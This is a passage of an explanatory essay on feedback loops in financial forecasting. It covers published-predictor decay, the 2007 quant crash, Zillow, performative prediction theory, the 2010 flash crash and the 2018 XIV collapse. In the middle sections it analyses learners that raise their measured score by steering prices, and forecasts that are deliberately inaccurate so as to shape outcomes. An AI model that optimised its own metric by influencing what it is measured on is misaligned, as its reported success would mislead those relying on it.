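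Schmitt offers no market data and says his numerical example isn't evidence about any real asset. Three well-known cases give some idea of how often feedback is the cause when a good forecast fails, though none is known to have involved a program that learned by trial and error.

### The decay of published predictors

Academics have found many characteristics of companies, such as size or recent returns, that seem to predict which shares will do well. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they used past prices to simulate a strategy that usually bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short (borrowed and sold) the worst fifth. The average strategy earned 0.58 percent a month over the period that the original study covered.

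McLean and Pontiff then found that returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. Overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones, should lower returns as soon as the original data end, because nobody could have fitted the predictor to later data. They therefore treat 26 percent as the most that overfitting can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it.

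On that estimate, feedback accounts for slightly more than half of the decline, but the exact split is uncertain. When McLean and Pontiff removed effects shared by all the predictors in the same month, such as cheaper trading, the part of the decline that came with publication shrank to about 23 percent of the original return. The earlier decline is also hard to explain. Returns were about as high as before in the first year after the original data ended, whereas overfitting should have lowered them immediately. Most of the fall that followed came before the typical paper was online, so it is hard to attribute to investors who had read the paper. These finer estimates are noisy, and I wouldn't rely on them much.

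The evidence that investors responded at all is stronger. After publication, short sellers moved towards the shares that each strategy would sell. Returns also fell less for predictors that relied on shares risky or expensive to trade, as you would expect if traders were competing the profits away.

Schmitt cites this decay as an example of his second theorem, but the data support only half of it. Predictors with higher original returns lost more. However, McLean and Pontiff estimate that a typical predictor kept about 45 percent of its original return, whether that return was high or low. A strategy that had earned 1 percent a month would then earn 0.45 percent, and one that had earned 0.5 percent would earn about 0.22 percent. Crowding narrowed the gaps between predictors' returns but did not, on average, reverse their ranking.

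### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses, although the overall stock market was fairly calm at first. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general kind on real prices. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, on the assumption that the moves will reverse.

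The strategy lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. With eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital, which the authors thought realistic, it lost just over a quarter of its capital in the first three days.

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund with similar holdings sold them in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. The other funds lost money and cut their own positions to reduce risk, which moved prices further in the same direction. In their follow-up paper (2008), they found signs that the selling had begun in July and that traders who normally act as market makers began pulling back on 8 August. They call both accounts speculative because the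 evidence is indirect.

If Khandani and Lo are right, the losses are very weak evidence of how well the funds forecast. In their hypothetical example, many funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. This strategy has no predictive value, but if one big fund abandoned it quickly, all the others would lose money.

Friday's gain is the best evidence that most of the loss was feedback. It equals 86 percent of the three-day loss, and if bad news about the companies had moved the prices, there would have been no reason for them to jump back. The 86 percent doesn't exactly measure how much of the original price move reversed, because the strategy's positions change each day. Selection by counterparties also contributed to the loss. Buying stocks that have just fallen often means buying from someone in a hurry to sell, which is usually profitable, but that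 week the sellers had much more to sell.

The forecast of risk did fail. The funds, and presumably their lenders, judged risk from past volatility, and by that standard the simulated three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations. The past data came from years in which nobody had sold such a portfolio in a rush, so the estimate left out a danger that the funds' popularity had created.

The years before the crash fit Schmitt's theorem better than the crash does. The simulated strategy's average return fell from 1.38 percent a day in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as money poured into funds of this type. Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, because it ignores trading costs. Crowding probably caused some of the decline, but so did calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked. By 2007 a fund needed about nine dollars of positions per dollar of capital to match the strategy's 1998 return,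 and this borrowing made a modest loss dangerous.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them within months. It based its offers on forecasts of their future prices. In the third quarter of 2021, according to Michigan Public (2021), it bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032 and lost about $304 million on the business. It had paid more for houses than it now expected to recover by selling them. Zillow announced it would close the business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

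Ordinary forecast error explains much of this. House prices rose a record 19.9 percent in the year to August (Fortune, 2021), and then the boom began to fade. Zillow seems to have bought most heavily in a price range where annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48 percent in May to about 3 percent, according to a Bank of America estimate in a second Fortune article (2021). A model that learned from the boom would have bid too much even if it had never bought a house. Delays made this worse. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* mentions a backlog of renovations, and the longer a house waits for repairs, the further ahead the company has to forecast.

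Zillow may have lost more because sellers chose which offers to accept. Suppose its estimates are right on average, but half are $10,000 too high and half are $10,000 too low. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only good offers, Zillow buys the half it overvalued and loses $10,000 on each home. A test on historical data would show an average error of zero, because it would include the homes whose owners would have refused. Unlike Schmitt's feedback, this selection changes which houses Zillow buys without changing what any house is worth.

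The size of this effect at Zillow is uncertain, because the company's overall loss doesn't show whether it overpaid for homes in general or mainly for the ones it managed to buy. A comparison of its pricing errors on accepted offers with those on refused offers for homes that later sold to other buyers would settle the question.

Zillow's effect on house prices was probably the smallest of the three. Zillow could have raised prices in neighbourhoods where it bought many homes, and lowered them again when it had thousands to sell. But it bought fewer than 10,000 homes in a quarter, which is very few for a country the size of the United States, and the whole market was slowing anyway.

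## What does a learner settle on when its own actions move the price?

A company whose forecasting model stops working usually retrains it on recent data. If the model's own trades helped produce that data, the retrained model will trade differently and change the data again. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that still fits the data it produces, or the model can keep changing forever. Nearly all the evidence on which happens comes from mathematics and simulation.

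### Can a published forecast come true?

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasts defeat themselves (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If a forecast carries enough authority, people act on it, and their actions change the outcome. One of his examples was Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride the train to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. But then Moriarty should expect that, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on.

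Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose a ministry forecasts the price of wheat, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high. If the ministry announces a price of p dollars, the actual price is 12 − p/2 dollars. Announcing $10 leads to a price of $7, which makes the forecast wrong, but announcing $8 leads to a price of $8.

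The general argument can be made with a graph of the actual price against the announced forecast, where both always lie between $0 and $20. The actual price can't be below a forecast of $0 or above a forecast of $20, so if the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line where the two are equal. Herbert Simon published the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

The argument fails if the curve jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest case, an outcome that is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No forecast is correct, and a forecaster who always predicts the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Prices also jump, since they move in whole cents, but these jumps make a forecast wrong by only about a cent. A more serious jump would occur if lenders called in their loans whenever a forecast fell below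 some level.

Economists disagreed about how often correct forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that such forecasts may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

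Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handled the jumps by letting the forecaster randomize. In the example with no correct forecast, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 0.49 or 0.50. The outcome is then 1 about half the time, so anyone who treats 0.49 and 0.50 as the same will find the forecasts accurate on average. He proved that a learning program can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests of this kind, however people react.

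He also proved that such forecasts can be the worst possible. Suppose the chance that a share rises tomorrow always equals the chance the forecaster announces. Announcing 50 percent is perfectly accurate on average but gives no information about whether the share will rise. Announcing 100 percent would have been right every time. So Morgenstern was wrong that an accurate public forecast is impossible, but accuracy alone doesn't make a forecast useful.

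### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and Zrnic's 2020 paper started performative prediction, the branch of machine learning theory in which deploying a predictor changes the data it is judged on. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model with those settings is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an observation Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

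PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z coming from D(θ).

(Schmitt's deployment risk applies the same idea to forecasts that drive trades.)

The settings appear twice in this formula, so a model can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so a company that retrains until nothing changes has found a stable model, though not necessarily an optimal one.

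A small trading example shows the difference. Each morning a learner buys x units of a share, and each evening it sells them. The return on each unit is g − kx, where g is the return without its trading and k is how much each unit it buys lowers the return. The learner's score is its profit minus a charge for risk:

score = (g − kx)x − (c/2)x².

Suppose the learner looks at yesterday's return and treats it as a fact about the market. The best position is then that return divided by c, so its next position is (g − kx)/c. Here is what happens with g = 6 and c = 2, starting from no position:

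| Day | Position if k = 1 | Position if k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.88 | −4.88 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 10.31 |

With k = 1, the learner overshoots, corrects and settles on a position of 2. It observes a return of 4 there, for which it would again choose 4/2 = 2, so it stays and scores 4. A learner that counts its own impact maximizes 6x − 2x², so it buys only 1.5 units and scores 4.5.

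The retrained learner can't discover this from its data. The data show a return of 4 per unit, and if that return were fixed, buying 1.5 units would score 3.75, less than its current score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected while a stable model is in use never favor a different model.

With k = 3 there is still a stable position, 1.2, but the learner never reaches it. Each day's error is 1.5 times the previous day's and has the opposite sign, so the learner alternates between buying and selling short in ever larger amounts.

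### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss. γ is its minimum curvature, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best setting. β is how strongly a change in the data pulls on that setting. In the trading example ε is k, γ is c and β is 1, so the condition is k < c. They also showed that if any of their assumptions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

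The condition also applies to Schmitt's example. His full-strength forecaster could have stayed accurate at full adoption by predicting about 0.43 of the signal, but retraining would not have reached that fraction. With feedback of 1.35, its successive forecasts would be 1, −0.35, 1.47 and −0.99 times the signal. Retraining converges on an accurate forecast only if adoption stays below about 0.74.

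Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. This limit is reassuring when feedback is weak, but it is less useful in the trading example. If positions there can range from 0 to 3, the limit is also 3, which excludes nothing, while the actual distance is 0.5.

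### When buying raises the score

So far the learner's buying has lowered its return. But a fund that values its holdings at the latest price can record a higher return because its own buying raised that price, as the fund with a million shares did. The sign of the kx term then changes, and the measured return becomes g + kx. In this example, g = 6, c = 4 and k = 1.

Retraining now moves from 0 to 1.5, 1.88 and 1.97, and settles on 2 units, with a score of 8. The learner that anticipates its own effect on the price maximizes 6x − x², so it buys 3 units and scores 9.

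Foresight cut the position from 2 to 1.5 in the first case, but here it raises the position from 2 to 3. A learner that accounts for its own impact trades less when the impact is a cost and more when the impact improves its score. People often suggest that a trading program should take its market impact into account. Whether that makes it safer depends on how the designer measures its success.

The difference is large if the learner's effect on the price fades before anyone can benefit from it. The true return is then 6 per unit, and the best position after the charge for risk is 1.5 units, which is worth 4.5. The retrained learner's 2 units are worth 4, and the far-sighted learner's 3 units are worth nothing, although its score is 9.

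Stronger feedback widens the gap between retraining and far-sighted learning. If k is 2 and nothing else changes, retraining converges to a position of 3. But the far-sighted learner's score is now 6x, which has no maximum, so it would buy until it ran out of money or reached a limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that even when retraining is certain to converge, the performative risk can be concave, so that the search for an optimal model runs to an extreme.

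### Controlling strong feedback

Convergence theorems of this kind mostly assume weak feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies strong feedback, using a retraining rule of the same form as the trading example. Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions, which has the same effect as raising c. In the trading example, the positions grew without limit with c = 2 and k = 3. If c is raised to 5, the learner divides the observed return by 5 instead of 2, so its errors shrink by two fifths each day and it settles on 0.75.

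That is also the optimal position for the original score, because the extra penalty of 3 equals k. In this example, a learner that penalizes itself by an additional k per unit always converges to the optimum, but it has to know k to do so.

Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the feedback. The first column of the table has the positions 0, 3 and 1.5, so the first change is 3 and the second is −1.5, a ratio of −0.5. Multiplying this ratio by c gives a feedback of −1. The same calculation works for the second column, where the positions never settle.

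This works only if nothing else changed between the two rounds. If good news had raised g from 6 to 7, the third position would have been 2 and the learner would have estimated k at 0.67 instead of 1. Daily returns are also very noisy, so Schmitt's fund needed thousands of coin flips to measure its impact.

Hardt's main result is more optimistic. Suppose clicks on a website depend 90 percent on how prominently the site displays an item and only 10 percent on the item's quality. He proves that retraining, with a suitable penalty or rescaling, still ends up ranking the items by quality. He calls quality the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The model's predictions end up too large or too small, but in the right proportions.

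That should worry a trader less than the usual warnings about feedback loops, but the result holds only if the feedback is equally strong everywhere. Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback allow the ranking to change, and feedback in markets is uneven because the same order moves the price of a thinly traded share much more than that of a busy one. For example, if c = 4 and buying raises the measured return, retraining settles on 2 units of a busy share with g = 6 and k = 1, but 2.5 units of a thinly traded share with g = 5 and k = 2. Without any foresight, the learner holds more of the worse share because its own purchases raise that share's measured return more.

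### Learning about people and steering them

The two ways to improve a score have names. Suppose a company currently uses model φ and considers switching to θ. The performative risk of θ is its loss on the current data, plus the change in its loss when the data respond to the switch:

PR(θ) = R(θ on D(φ)) + [R(θ on D(θ)) − R(θ on D(φ))].

Reducing the first term is learning, and reducing the second is steering. In both examples, all of the improvement comes from steering. In the first trading example, moving from 2 units to 1.5 loses 0.25 on the current data but gains 0.75 from the better price. When buying raises the score, moving from 2 units to 3 loses 2 on the current data but gains 3 by pushing up the measured return.

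A forecaster whose forecasts influence the outcome can sometimes reduce its average error by making an inaccurate forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, although the chance of heads is then only 77 percent. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

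Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much steering a firm can do. A firm's performative power is the most that it could change people's data, on average, by choosing a different model:

P = the largest value, over all models f the firm could use, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is person u's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be under model f. They had websites in mind, and they propose estimating P from how much more often people click on an item when a site moves it to the top. For a trader, the closest equivalent is market impact, which researchers have measured much more thoroughly.

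A firm that ignores its own influence provably loses at most 4LP compared with the best it could do, where L is again the loss's sensitivity to the data. A trader whose orders barely move prices therefore has little to gain from steering them.

Power also depends on how many firms share it. Suppose that N identical traders each take a position and that the return depends on their average position. Each trader allows for its own share of the impact but takes the others' trades as given. The positions they settle on are:

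| Number of traders | Buying lowers the return (c = 2) | Buying raises the measured return (c = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| Very many | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As the number of traders grows, each one's influence shrinks and the traders approach the stable position. Hardt and colleagues prove this for firms in general, and add that if all the firms collude, they regain the power of a single firm and choose the optimal model. For the traders on the right of the table, that would mean 3 units each. Competition therefore limits steering, whether the steering would have reduced trading or increased it.

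In another of their models, competition between two firms for the same customers eliminates their performative power. Competition is less able to remove price impact, because a large purchase uses up offers in the order book no matter how many rivals the buyer has.

### Market makers who follow the same formula

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, apply these ideas to market makers. In a standard formula from 2008, by Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov, a market maker sets the midpoint of its two quotes at

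r = s − ρqσ²(T − t),

where s is the current price, q is the stock it holds, σ is volatility, ρ is its dislike of risk and T − t is the time left in the trading session. If it holds too much stock, it lowers both quotes to attract buyers and discourage sellers. If it is short of stock, it raises them.

The formula assumes that the price moves at random, whatever the market maker quotes. Kleitsikas and colleagues suppose instead that so many firms use it that the price moves towards their quotes:

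ds = a(r − s)dt + σdW.

In a short time dt, the price moves part of the way toward r, at a speed set by a, and also receives a random shock σdW. When a is zero, this is the ordinary random price. When a is large, the firms' habits cause most of the price's movement.

Whenever the firms hold too much stock, they lower their quotes, which hurts them because the price falls while they still own it. A trader who knows their quoting formula can predict the fall. If the other firms are short of stock, the trader can buy early, wait for their higher quotes to raise the price, and then sell.

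Kleitsikas and colleagues simulated three strategies, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The average profits for a medium dislike of risk were:

| Strength of the pull (a) | Standard formula | Quotes centred on the price | Trader who anticipates the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 59.8 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 30.7 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| 19 | 11.3 | 59.0 | 115.2 |

In the simulation, the anticipating trader's profits more than double, while the standard firm's almost disappear because of its own effect on the price. Each strategy fills orders from random customers, and the price responds only to the standard formula, so the simulation doesn't quite show the trader taking the firm's money. In a real market, the anticipating trader would probably take some of its profit from standard firms, but its trades would also move the price, which the simulation leaves out.

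At a pull of 10, the anticipating trader's profit varied so much between runs that the standard formula earned more per unit of risk. At a pull of 5, centring quotes on the current price was more profitable than anticipating other participants. Kleitsikas and colleagues chose the strengths of the pull rather than estimating them from trading records, so the table doesn't show which row is closest to a real market.

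They call the anticipating strategy "performatively optimal", but they use the term differently from Perdomo and colleagues. The anticipating trader makes one best reply to what the others already do. If everyone copied it, the price would behave differently and the reply would no longer be best.

So they also look for a stable strategy, one that remains the best reply when the whole market uses it. For market makers who care only about average profit and trade on a belief about where the price is heading, the only stable belief is that it isn't heading anywhere. Any other belief moves the price in a way that someone can exploit. For market makers who worry about their stock, the stable midpoint is

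r = s − ρqσ²(e^(a(T − t)) − 1)/a.

This adjusts the quotes for unwanted stock more strongly than the standard formula does, and usually far too strongly to be practical. At the start of a simulated session, with a share price of 100 and one unit of stock, the standard formula lowers the midpoint by 0.80. With a pull of only 1, the stable formula lowers it by about 1,760, which would make the price negative, so a market could not settle there. Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that the stable strategy exists, under simplifying assumptions about how stock builds up, but they don't simulate it.

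### Several learners at once

When several models retrain in the same market, each model's data depend on all the others. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, use hedge funds as their motivating example. Each fund predicts the same price, and its capital determines how far its prediction pushes the price in the opposite direction. After each round, the funds adjust their models a little in the direction that would have reduced their error, rather than refitting them from scratch. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

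Piliouras and Yu proved that the funds reach a stable point if they learn slowly enough. They also proved that for any fixed learning rate, however small, there is a level of total influence above which the system can become chaotic. Total influence grows with the number of funds, so a stable group can become unstable when more funds join, even if every fund keeps the same learning rate.

Chaos has an exact meaning here. The process involves no randomness, but it has infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come as close together as you like and always separate again.

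In the simulation, a model divides its weight between two pieces of information, and the stable share for the first is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, a model that starts at 0.20 moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34 without settling at 0.7. According to the formula, at this learning rate the stable share stops attracting nearby models once total influence passes about 8.5. At a learning rate of 0.01, that limit rises to about 47.

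In the position example, positions could only settle or grow without limit, because nothing restricted their size. Here the weights must stay between 0 and 1, so a model that overshoots has to come back. Real funds also have position limits, so endless irregular movement is more plausible for them than positions that grow forever.

The proof covers less than the hedge-fund story suggests. It considers only funds that start with identical models and learn at identical speeds, so they act as one large fund. Piliouras and Yu note that a single learner with enough influence can become chaotic too. The chaos in the proof therefore depends on the funds' total influence, not on disagreement or rivalry between them. The proof also guarantees chaos from only some starting points, and the others could still lead to a regular cycle.

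### What real markets do differently

All these results assume that the same model always produces the same data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge this and regard the simplicity as a virtue. But in a market, a purchase's effect on the price depends on what happened before it. The learner in the position example sells everything each evening and starts again. If it kept its 2 units overnight, it would not have to buy them again, so its impact would fade and the return would rise from 4 towards 6. The learner would then buy more units, so 2 would no longer be stable.

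Square-root impact also violates the condition for convergence, because a very small first purchase has a disproportionately large effect that no finite ε can bound. But with a return of 6 − √x and c = 2, retraining still converges to 2.25. The theorem's conditions guarantee convergence, but retraining can still converge in a market that violates them.

Noise is a bigger obstacle, because the calculations above use average returns, which a trader never sees. Perdomo and colleagues extend their theorem to limited data, but the data required grows very fast with the number of variables. With ten variables, their guarantee requires about a thousand times as much data in every round to halve the remaining error. The market would change before a fund had collected enough data to retrain.

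Other traders also learn, as one would expect from Lucas's argument. If they notice the learner's orders, both g and k change. Hardt allows for this and finds that, if the feedback is weak enough, the starting point eventually stops affecting a retrained model. But if the market keeps changing, the model may have no single point to settle on. For market makers, Kleitsikas and colleagues leave open what happens when several traders anticipate one another.

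Retraining treats the latest returns as given, but a reinforcement learning program in a market that responds to it can try different positions and compare the scores they earn. It can find, without a theory of market impact, that 1.5 units score better than 2, or that 3 score better than 2 when buying raises the measured return.

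## What have algorithmic trading incidents shown about feedback?

Accidents in real markets provide a different kind of evidence from equations and simulations of retraining, in which the researcher sets the strength of the feedback. Several times, trading programs have acted on a number that their own trades were changing, or that other programs were changing in response to those trades. The best-documented of these programs followed fixed rules.

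### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No news explained either move. Most research on the crash concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and was then worth about $55,000.

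At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the sale in a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length. The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

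Volume is a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb if buyers intend to keep what they buy, but many buyers that afternoon did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to end the day holding almost nothing, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The regulators' staff and Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, both describe this loop.

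Some invented numbers show how strong the loop could be. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times, counting the first sale. Total volume V then settles where

V = 10,000 + 0.09nV, or V = 10,000 / (1 − 0.09n).

The program sells about 990 contracts a minute if n is 1, about 1,640 if n is 5, and 9,000 if n is 10. If n is 12, volume never settles. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had a multiplier of the same form, but theirs worked through the price.

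By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues could see who was buying because their trading records identified every account. The sixteen most active high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The traders who bought most of the difference were probably selling the matching shares at the same time, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

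Just before the low point, the high-frequency accounts rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. At 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's system then stopped trading for five seconds. The price began to recover when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it started.

Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Shares could trade at one cent because market makers had posted "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept.

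Kirilenko and colleagues also measured how the high-frequency accounts' holdings moved with the price, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as over the three previous days. They draw no conclusion about causes from this, but it suggests that the programs weren't malfunctioning. The programs held small positions and got rid of them quickly, as they did every day, but this time there were few other buyers.

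### The dispute over the cause

The exchange denied that the sale was to blame. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The first of these figures is less of a problem for the regulators' account than it looks. A program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will make up a smaller share of current sales when volume is rising. If volume nearly doubles in a minute, that share falls to just under 5 percent, even though the program is selling faster than before. Many of the other sales were also by firms reselling contracts they had just bought, while the fund needed buyers who would keep its contracts.

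The exchange's second point is stronger. The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in about thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* gives 2:51 as the end of the sale, so the program sold the other 40,000 at about 7,000 a minute. The price therefore recovered while the program was selling more than twice as fast as it had during the fall. The loop between sales and volume can't have caused the crash without a shortage of buyers.

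Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* links the shortage to a breakdown in arbitrage. Traders normally keep the E-mini's price in line with funds that hold the same shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The paper offers "suggestive evidence" that this arbitrage broke down before the crash, which left the seller with only the buyers in its own market. At one point the E-mini was more than 1 percent cheaper than the equivalent fund. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the value of the sale.

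In 2015, American authorities named another suspect in the crash of 6 May 2010, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. His program placed large sell orders some way above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them, a practice called spoofing. Hedgeweek reports that a court order found that these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders and that the program changed them more than 81,000 times that day. CFTC (2015) alleged that the orders contributed to the conditions behind the crash. CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

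That admission doesn't settle whether Sarao caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every change to the visible order book and found that orders as far from the market price as his had almost no relation to later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the regulators' original account consistent with the data. But they concede that nobody can rule out that other firms' programs read those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

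The large sale probably mattered, since it was several times bigger than anything the fast traders were willing to hold. No one knows how much the volume rule added to its effect. Measuring that would require rerunning the afternoon with the same sale at a steady pace, and a simulation would depend on guesses about how everyone else's programs would have reacted.

### The volatility products of 5 February 2018

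The feedback is clearer in the second case, because the rule was public and anyone could work out in advance what it would require.

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, calculated from option prices. Traders can't buy the VIX itself, but they can buy futures on it, and by 2018 several companies sold products tied to those futures. One was XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse. XIV moved opposite to an index of VIX futures each day, so it gained 1 percent if the futures index fell by 1 percent. Other products promised twice the futures index's daily change.

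To keep these promises, the issuers had to adjust their futures positions every day. This is what a 10 percent rise in the futures requires:

| | Inverse product | Double product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets before the rise | $100 | $100 |
| Futures position before | −$100 | $200 |
| Futures position after | −$110 | $220 |
| Assets after | $90 | $120 |
| Position needed for tomorrow | −$90 | $240 |
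| Futures to buy | $20 | $20 |

The products are opposite bets, but after a rise both must buy the same amount of futures. In general, a product with assets A that promises m times the daily change must buy m(m − 1)Ar of futures after a rise of r, which is 2Ar for both m = −1 and m = 2.

If the buying raises the futures price, r grows and the issuers have to buy more. The multiplier has the same form as before but depends on the products' assets, so the products became more dangerous as they became more popular. According to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), a review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, the main products had about $4 billion in assets at the end of 2017.

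On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell about 4 percent. By the 4 p.m. close, XIV's calculated value had dropped from $108.37 to $72.59. With nearly 15 million notes outstanding, the formula implies that XIV's issuer alone had to buy about $1.1 billion of futures. BIS found signs that other traders had started buying around 3:30 because they knew the issuers would have to buy before 4:15. In the minute at 4:08, 115,862 contracts were traded, about a quarter of the whole market.

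The most detailed account of the next few minutes comes from investors' allegations in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to take as true at that stage of the case. The investors alleged that Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 contracts in the fifteen minutes after the close. XIV's value fell to about $20 by 4:09 and to just over $4 by 4:15, a loss of more than 96 percent in a day (BIS gives 84 percent). A fall of 80 percent allowed Credit Suisse to end the notes, and it did, paying holders $5.99 each.

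Some of the rise in the futures was a response to the fall in shares, but the futures seem to have risen much more than that fall would explain. Investors argue in their complaint that a 4 percent fall in the S&P 500 should have raised VIX futures by 15 to 25 percent, whereas the futures nearly doubled. This comparison comes from one side of a lawsuit, but BIS reached a similar conclusion using a model, estimating that the VIX rose far more than expectations of future volatility did. BIS also describes a second loop, in which dealers who sold VIX futures to the issuers protected themselves by selling E-minis, which pushed share prices down further.

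The published value of XIV's notes also stopped moving that evening. SEC (2021) found that the company behind the futures index had an undisclosed feature that repeated the last value whenever the index moved too far. The feature was meant to keep out bad data, but it hid the fall in XIV's value from buyers. XIV's published value stayed at about $24 to $27 until 5:09, while the notes were really worth a little over $4. According to the complaint, investors bought more than $700 million of them in that hour. The index company paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

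The lawsuit is about whether Credit Suisse wanted this to happen. Similar purchases had pushed XIV down in 2011, 2015 and 2016, and the investors allege that the bank learned from those episodes, sold millions more notes and then profited from the collapse. The appeals court let the manipulation claims go ahead, and the investors' lawyers filed Cohen Milstein's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* in March 2026, but the claims remain allegations. Outsiders can't easily tell an innocent hedge from a manipulative one, because both consist of the same purchases. If the allegations are true, people at the bank did the learning, since the products themselves followed a formula in their sales documents.

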